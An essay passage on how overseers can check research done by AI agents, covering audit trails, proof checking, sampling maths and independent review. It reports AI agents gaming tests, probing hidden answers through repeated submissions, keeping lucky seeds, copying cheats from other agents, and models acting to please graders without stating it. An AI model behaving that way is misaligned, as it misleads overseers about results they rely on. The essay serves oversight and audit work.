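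Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection did. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. However, most agents ignored a warning once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

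The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task was a programming problem that honest code could not fully pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so cheating may be less common in ordinary research. But in one experiment, a third of the agents in teams cheated without a planted example, in the first round, when the shared record was still empty.

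If 50 agents have read the same record and reach the same answer, they do not provide 50 independent confirmations. A search for identical code would not have found the copying, at least in the first experiment, because every agent that cheated wrote its own version.

### Results that carry their own check

An overseer can ignore almost all of this when the result is a formal proof. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof that the kernel accepts is equally valid whether a professor or a language model wrote it, and whether or not the writer copied the idea. Having discarded 19 earlier attempts doesn't weaken the proof either, though it would cast doubt on the measured performance of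 a spam filter picked as the best of 20.

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. The kernel will then reject every attempt to prove it, so the mistake soon comes to light. But if an error in a definition limits *n* to multiples of 4, the statement is true but much weaker, and can be proved with an argument of Fermat's own. The kernel would accept that short proof, and a careless reader would think the machine had proved the full theorem.

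A proof can also rest on contradictory assumptions, which make any statement provable, or on an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion. Some conventions can mislead readers too, such as Lean's rule that subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement, its definitions and the list of axioms, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

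No program can check an experiment in this way, because the experiment's conclusion is about something outside the text. Rerunning the code doesn't show that the data are real, that they resemble the cases people care about, or that the AI system tried only one method.

Some results lie in between. Anyone can time Fable's image classifier again, and code that passes a set of tests on one computer will normally pass on another. But the cheats in Vaid's experiments also passed the automatic tests. With a faulty test, as with a badly stated theorem, the machine correctly checks the wrong thing. Tests are also weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a proof covers every case in the statement.

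### A usable audit trail

An overseer needs an audit trail to check an experiment. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of all research that AI systems conduct autonomously. This goes well beyond the version histories that NeurIPS demanded, which documented only the writing.

The trail should record the exact version and settings of every model, so that an outsider can see whether a result depends on one model and can try to repeat the work. Luo and colleagues could not run The AI Scientist v2 in its standard form because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models the system used, so they had to substitute another. Even a rerun with the right version may give a different result, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a provider may change a model without changing its name.

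Complete prompts show what the user asked for, including any hint about the desired result. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The trail should also include the model's replies, but an overseer shouldn't take the reasons in them at face value because, as Vaid points out, a model's written reasoning can omit the actual causes of its behaviour.

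The log should include every run, even those that crashed or gave an unwelcome result. This is the best protection against selective reporting, because a reader can count how many filters the system tried before one gave a good result. A researcher could get around this by doing some runs elsewhere and leaving them out of the log. An overseer can look for missing runs by comparing the log with the computing bills, which come from outside the research team, as the survey firm's answer about LaCour did. If the logged runs total 300 hours and the cloud provider charged for 410, the researcher has to explain the other 110, which may have gone on fixing bugs.

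The log should record a hash of the dataset for each run. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single digit produces a completely different code, so a reader can tell whether the system switched to a smaller or synthetic dataset without disclosing it, as both systems did in the leakage test. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the data are real, so the trail must also record where the data came from, preferably with a source that an outsider can ask.

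A code history shows every change to the programs and when it happened. It can reveal test data in the training set, or a scoring script that someone rewrote after seeing disappointing results. But researchers can rewrite the history before publishing it, and the published code may not be the code that ran. Each run should therefore record which version of the code it used.

Human decisions are easy to forget because no program logs them automatically. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions in their experiments: they fixed a software bug, gave the agents another 24 hours and asked for a clearer rewrite. Such a list helps show who was responsible for a choice and how much the system did alone. But a list that covers only one project can mislead because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, a developer can submit many AI-generated papers and report only the ones that reviewers accept. Registering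 each project before it starts would make the abandoned ones visible.

All of this is worth little if the researcher can edit it afterwards. One remedy is to link the entries, so that the hash of each entry depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the hash stored with entry *i*. Altering entry 5 changes its hash and every later one. A researcher who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest hash to an outside body at short intervals, such as every hour. The researcher then can't change older entries without contradicting the outside body's record. This doesn't prevent someone from logging a false entry in the first place, and it can't restore a run that nobody logged.

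With AI-conducted research, the agent must not be able to alter the log either. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept a running research log, but such a log is the agent's own account of its work. The researchers searched the raw exchanges and the code for hidden experiments. The software that runs the agent should record these automatically, in storage the agent can neither write to nor read. An auditor needs to see every rejected cheat, but Vaid's results suggest that other agents may copy a cheat if they can see it, even when it is marked as rejected.

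## Which lessons hold for automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is research by AI on how to make AI systems behave as intended. For example, a company might have AI agents look for a training method that stops a chatbot from lying, then use that method on its next model. The company knows that AI did the work, so it doesn't need an AI text detector. But an overseer still has to decide whether to rely on the findings, and a wrong decision could put an unsafe model into wide use.

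### Two studies at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two detailed accounts of such research in 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Progress is easy to measure. Let *w* be the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *s* its accuracy after training with the new method. The share of the gap that the method closes is:

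(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% of it in another five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method also closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

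The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. The researchers had removed the test answers from the agents' workspace, but an agent could submit predictions as often as it liked and see its score. Some agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the right answer to that question. Agents also repeated a training run with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set its starting conditions, and kept the luckiest result. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

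In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used stricter safeguards. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each attempt had to pass through several steps:

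1. The agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system locked the paper before any result existed.
2. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
3. The agent trained the model and sent it to a separate program for scoring, so it never saw the test questions.
4. The program also ran a benchmark whose existence the researchers had kept from the agents.

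For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. After about six hours of work on average, the agents also outdid 28 alignment researchers who had proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that luck inflates the agents' result, because it was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

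The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. They measured the early version's behaviour with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated situations designed to provoke misconduct. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result for one agent, but the final score came from the same kind of audit the agent had spent those hours trying to improve on, and it covered only the ten faults.

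In the main experiments, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three steps.

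### Why the findings are hard to check

In both studies, the agents had a number to improve. The blog version of the second study, also by Chen and colleagues, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim. There is no agreed measure of success for many alignment questions, such as whether good behavior in tests is evidence of good behavior when a model has real power.

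In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI systems that can do alignment research as well as top human experts. The three main obstacles he sees are that people may be unable to evaluate the work, that the systems may be scheming against them, and that there may be too little time or other resources. Carlsmith recommends automating empirical research first, because experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments. The results could then help with the conceptual problems.

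A reader who replied to the essay doubted that alignment research could keep pace with capabilities research. Developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue, and later by the output of chips and electricity, but they have to rely on fallible human judgment to measure progress in alignment. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but may not get a second try after a serious alignment failure. The reader concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

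The reply is right about the most dangerous failures, but it overstates the contrast. Customers complain when a chatbot lies or ignores instructions, so the market gives feedback on ordinary misbehaviour too, but not on how a model would behave if nobody could correct it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if none are scheming. They worry most about "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. On these tasks, they expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than people's and more likely to occur together.

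The model doing the research may also resemble the one it studies, as when one Claude model trained another. If both have the same fault, the model doing the research may not recognise it as a fault. Chen and colleagues do not report that this happened, but their ten measures could not have revealed a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

### Models that side with their grader

Developers train models with automated graders that score their answers. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model doesn't show which one it learned.

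Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing tasks while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

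| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The figures come from intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not describe the model OpenAI released. The trend also appeared on only some of the tasks. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes about its grader. Such a model could score very well on an alignment test and still behave badly where it expects no grader.

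This threatens automated alignment research in two ways. The agent doing the research may pursue a high score instead of a sound method, as several did in the Anthropic studies. The model it trains may learn to do well on the audit without otherwise changing. When Chen and colleagues used Petri to guide training, they rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on measuring that awareness correctly.

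### Strain on human reviewers

Human peer reviewers still check much alignment research, and AI has made their work harder. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop covers research into what happens inside neural networks, which many alignment researchers hope will reveal models' real aims. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. In an August 2026 analysis of this growth, the workshop's programme chairs said that, despite their expertise, they had often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

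The chairs screened the abstracts with Pangram and checked every reference list for invented works. A chair then read each flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59 papers, all for incomprehensible abstracts or flagrantly invented references. Unlike the NeurIPS chairs, they did not reject any paper on a detector score alone.

The chairs also ran the detector on the reviews, and it flagged the full text of 17% of the 2026 reviews as AI-written. Among the papers that the detector classified as heavily AI-written, 24 had at least one review that appeared AI-written and one that appeared human-written. For these papers, scores in the apparently AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average than in the apparently human-written ones.

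Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out better papers as the reason for AI reviewers' higher scores, but leaves other explanations. Models may favour text like their own, as Epoch AI's tests suggested. People who hand their reviewing to a chatbot may also be more lenient, and human reviewers may give lower scores to prose they recognise as AI-written. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the comparison covers only 24 papers. Even so, a laboratory that uses one model to write papers and a similar one to judge them has reason to expect inflated scores.

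### Insiders and raw records

Colleagues exposed many of the best-known frauds because they saw things that readers of the papers could not. Fewer people are placed to see such things in automated research, because a team of agents can finish hundreds of experiments before a person looks at any of them.

A person who follows the research may still not notice when an agent games its measure of success. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact studies the logs of its own automated research, and it learned only from them that an agent had spent part of a fairly successful run doing this. The researcher in charge had not noticed, despite knowing the task well.

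Agents can report cheating themselves, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. Other models copied the cheating instead, so a laboratory can't assume that one of its agents will report it. The laboratory would do better to let agents report directly to a person, since other agents may ignore the warning.

Raw records are more useful here than in most human research. Published papers normally omit agents' failed attempts, but Wen and colleagues point out that the logs keep them by default. Locking the papers in the August study also stopped agents from inventing a justification after seeing the result. A full audit trail would let an overseer check for both omitted failures and justifications invented afterward.

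The records even include the agents' written reasoning, which is something like a suspect's private notes. One agent in the August study called its repeated submissions "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". However, models do not always write down why they act. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. An overseer who searched only the written reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

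The main difficulty is the volume of text. Many of the 1,601 logs were too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor had to read them in parts. People will have to leave most of the reading to AI systems, which may miss the same problems that the researching agents miss.

### Replication and shared errors

When other physicists failed to reproduce Schön's results, they thought they lacked a rare laboratory skill. Agents can repeat an experiment at much lower cost, and no one has to learn such a skill. But several copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

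Suppose a reviewer misses a share *m* of unsound findings and a second reviewer misses the same share. If *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flawed findings and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. If they always miss the same findings, the figure stays at 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. An overseer should therefore use a different kind of model, or a person, for the second check, then plant errors in some findings and measure how often both reviewers miss them.

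A replication is also more informative if it changes the conditions. Wen and colleagues learned most about the limits of their agents' ideas when they tested those ideas on new tasks and on a production model. Chen and colleagues repeated their best methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained.

Some failures are too rare for either approach. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including it. Chen and colleagues concede that agents cannot work on failures that have no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days. Replicating a short test would not reveal failures that take days to appear.

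### Intent and deterrence

A misconduct committee must decide whether a researcher was at least reckless. An overseer can reject an AI agent's finding without settling this question, because an unsound result is useless whatever caused it. But misconduct rules could still apply to the people who set up the agent if they knew that it tended to cheat and published its results without checking them.

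The cause still matters for predicting other errors. A programming mistake may affect findings more or less at random. An agent that aims for a high score will make errors wherever the scoring is weakest, and one trying to sabotage the research would choose places where nobody looks. To identify the cause, investigators can copy a model, change its beliefs and see whether it behaves differently, which a university committee cannot do with a professor.

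Deterrence doesn't transfer so easily. If an institution audits a share *a* of all work, and cheating brings a gain *G* and a loss *L* when discovered, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

*a* × *L* > *G*

If 5% of papers are audited, the loss from being caught must be more than 20 times the gain to deter cheating. A researcher's career may well be worth that much. An AI agent has no career, and an arXiv ban would not affect it. Its developers can train it not to cheat, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. The agent might then cheat where it doesn't expect to be checked. It is safer to remove the opportunity to cheat, as Chen and colleagues did by keeping the test questions out of reach.

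Companies and their staff do have money and reputations to lose, so penalties for concealing bad results could still work on them.

### Investigators who need permission

An outsider who wants to check a laboratory's claims needs its data, and the laboratory can set conditions for sharing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

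According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

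Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

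METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. A university that investigates its own star professor has a conflict of interest too, but in the United States it has to answer to ORI. No such authority supports METR, which can only ask the company it is assessing to cooperate.

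In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose stricter terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had no data beyond Anthropic's internal report.

METR depends on Anthropic but has still criticized it publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

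Access to the private version of that report revealed that the public version, though it contained nothing invented, was more confident than the private one justified. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

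Such a review looks stronger than it is when the company cooperates. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR said that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill can catch overconfidence and honest error, but may well miss deliberate concealment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A court order made the files on Wyeth's ghostwriters public, but Congress could also keep commercially sensitive material confidential.

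### If someone checks every result

One might object that provenance doesn't matter once somebody has checked the result. A formal proof is valid whoever wrote it, and an overseer who has tested a training method may not care how many agents worked on it. Wen and colleagues' experience supports this view, since understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than thinking of those methods would have.

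The objection is correct when the check covers everything that matters. It also shows that one part of provenance, whether a person or a machine did the work, matters much less in automated alignment research than it does to a journal editor with a rule against AI writing.

But the check on an alignment finding rarely covers everything that matters. A benchmark measures how a model behaves when tested, while the overseer wants to know how it behaves in use. If a model scores 95% on an honesty test, the overseer also needs to know whether its training data imitated the test, how many methods the agents tried first, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested, none of which the score shows. Wen and colleagues also expect agents to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. The record of how an agent reached a result may then be most of the evidence.

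### Rechecking 45 findings out of 1,000

Checking every result may also cost too much. Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 AI-produced findings, of which 50 (5%) are unsound, and has time to recheck 45 chosen at random. Each has a 95% chance of being sound, so the probability of meeting at least one unsound finding is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90

This is a good way to discover that a problem exists, but it does little to remove it, because the overseer finds on average only two or three of the 50.

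| Findings rechecked | Chance of meeting at least one unsound finding | Unsound findings left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | about 48 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 45 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 25 |
| 900 | almost 100% | 5 |

Even if all 45 turn out to be sound, as many as 6.4% of the findings, or 64 in 1,000, could be unsound at the 95% confidence level. And if an error in one particular finding would be catastrophic, a random sample of 45 has only a 4.5% chance of including that finding, so the overseer should recheck such findings first.

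The calculation also assumes that a recheck always detects an unsound finding. If a recheck detects one only half the time, the chance of discovering a problem falls from 90% to 68%. If agents have learned to produce errors that reviewers overlook, and a recheck detects one only a tenth of the time, the chance falls to about 20%.

Provenance records can make rechecking more efficient. When given logs and code, the classifier that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. Among 1,000 findings, 50 of them unsound, it would flag 39 of the unsound findings and 285 of the sound ones. An overseer who rechecked all 324 flagged findings would catch those 39, compared with about 16 from rechecking 324 findings at random.

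The records are even more valuable once an overseer has discovered one unsound finding and needs to look for others. The committees in the Stapel case had to go through 137 publications to establish how far his fraud extended. Errors in automated research often have a common source, such as a mislabelled dataset or a cheat that one agent copied from another. If the overseer traces an unsound finding to a particular file, searching a complete log for the file's hash would take seconds and identify every other finding that used it. The search would miss unsound findings with a different cause.
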